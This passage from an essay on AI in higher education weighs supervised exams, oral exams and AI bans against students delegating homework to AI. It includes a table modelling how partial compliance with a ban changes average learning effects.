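Supervised exams show what students can do alone, but tests taken at home, like some of those in the ALEKS records, no longer do so reliably. If grades depended more on supervised work, students should also have less reason to delegate homework to AI, because a good homework mark would count for less.

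It's harder to show that such exams make students learn more. Neither the monthly exams in the Chinese study nor the graded ones in Turkey stopped students from having AI do their practice for them. More frequent tests might help more, because of the testing effect and because students seem to copy less when an exam is near. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning some classes to frequent supervised tests, as Li and colleagues did with AI tools.

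Some instructors have already changed their courses. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) describes replacing lectures with weekly closed-book tests. Students prepare from a written guide, and AI agents help the instructor draft the guides and tests and do a first round of marking. The instructor reviews all the AI's drafts before students see them, because students would learn any mistakes in the guides. Hendrick's *The Death of the University Degree* describes a Cornell professor who introduced oral exams in which students explain concepts face to face. According to *Science and Technology Daily*, other American professors now grade in-class writing and records of how students did their work. These examples do not show that students learn more.

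Supervision also has drawbacks. Giving 200 students a 15-minute oral exam each would take 50 hours. Some of the computer-based exams in Li and colleagues' trial used surveillance software, which some students may find intrusive. Exams can't easily test work that takes weeks, such as researching and revising a long essay. If a course drops such work because AI could do it, students who would have done it themselves lose the practice.

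### Bans

Experiments that withhold AI from a control group show roughly what a perfectly enforced ban would do. They suggest that banning GPT Base would have helped the students in Turkey, but that banning AI at Middlebury would have lowered scores.

A college can enforce an AI ban much more easily in an exam room than in a dormitory, and the students who obey the ban may not be the ones it would help. At the imaginary college in the first section, 40 of 100 students delegate their work to AI and lose 0.3 SD each, 20 use AI as a tutor and gain 0.3 SD each, and the other 40 don't use it.

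| Who obeys a ban | Average effect of AI on the class |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | −0.06 SD |
| Only the tutoring users | −0.12 SD |
| The tutoring users and half the delegating users | −0.06 SD |
| Everyone | 0 |

If all the tutoring users obey the ban, it raises the average only if more than half the delegating users obey too. Even if everyone obeyed, the ban would take away something useful from the 20 students AI was helping. Several instructors in Li and colleagues' trial had built their tools for students who are too shy to ask for help or who get stuck in the evening, when no teaching assistant is available.
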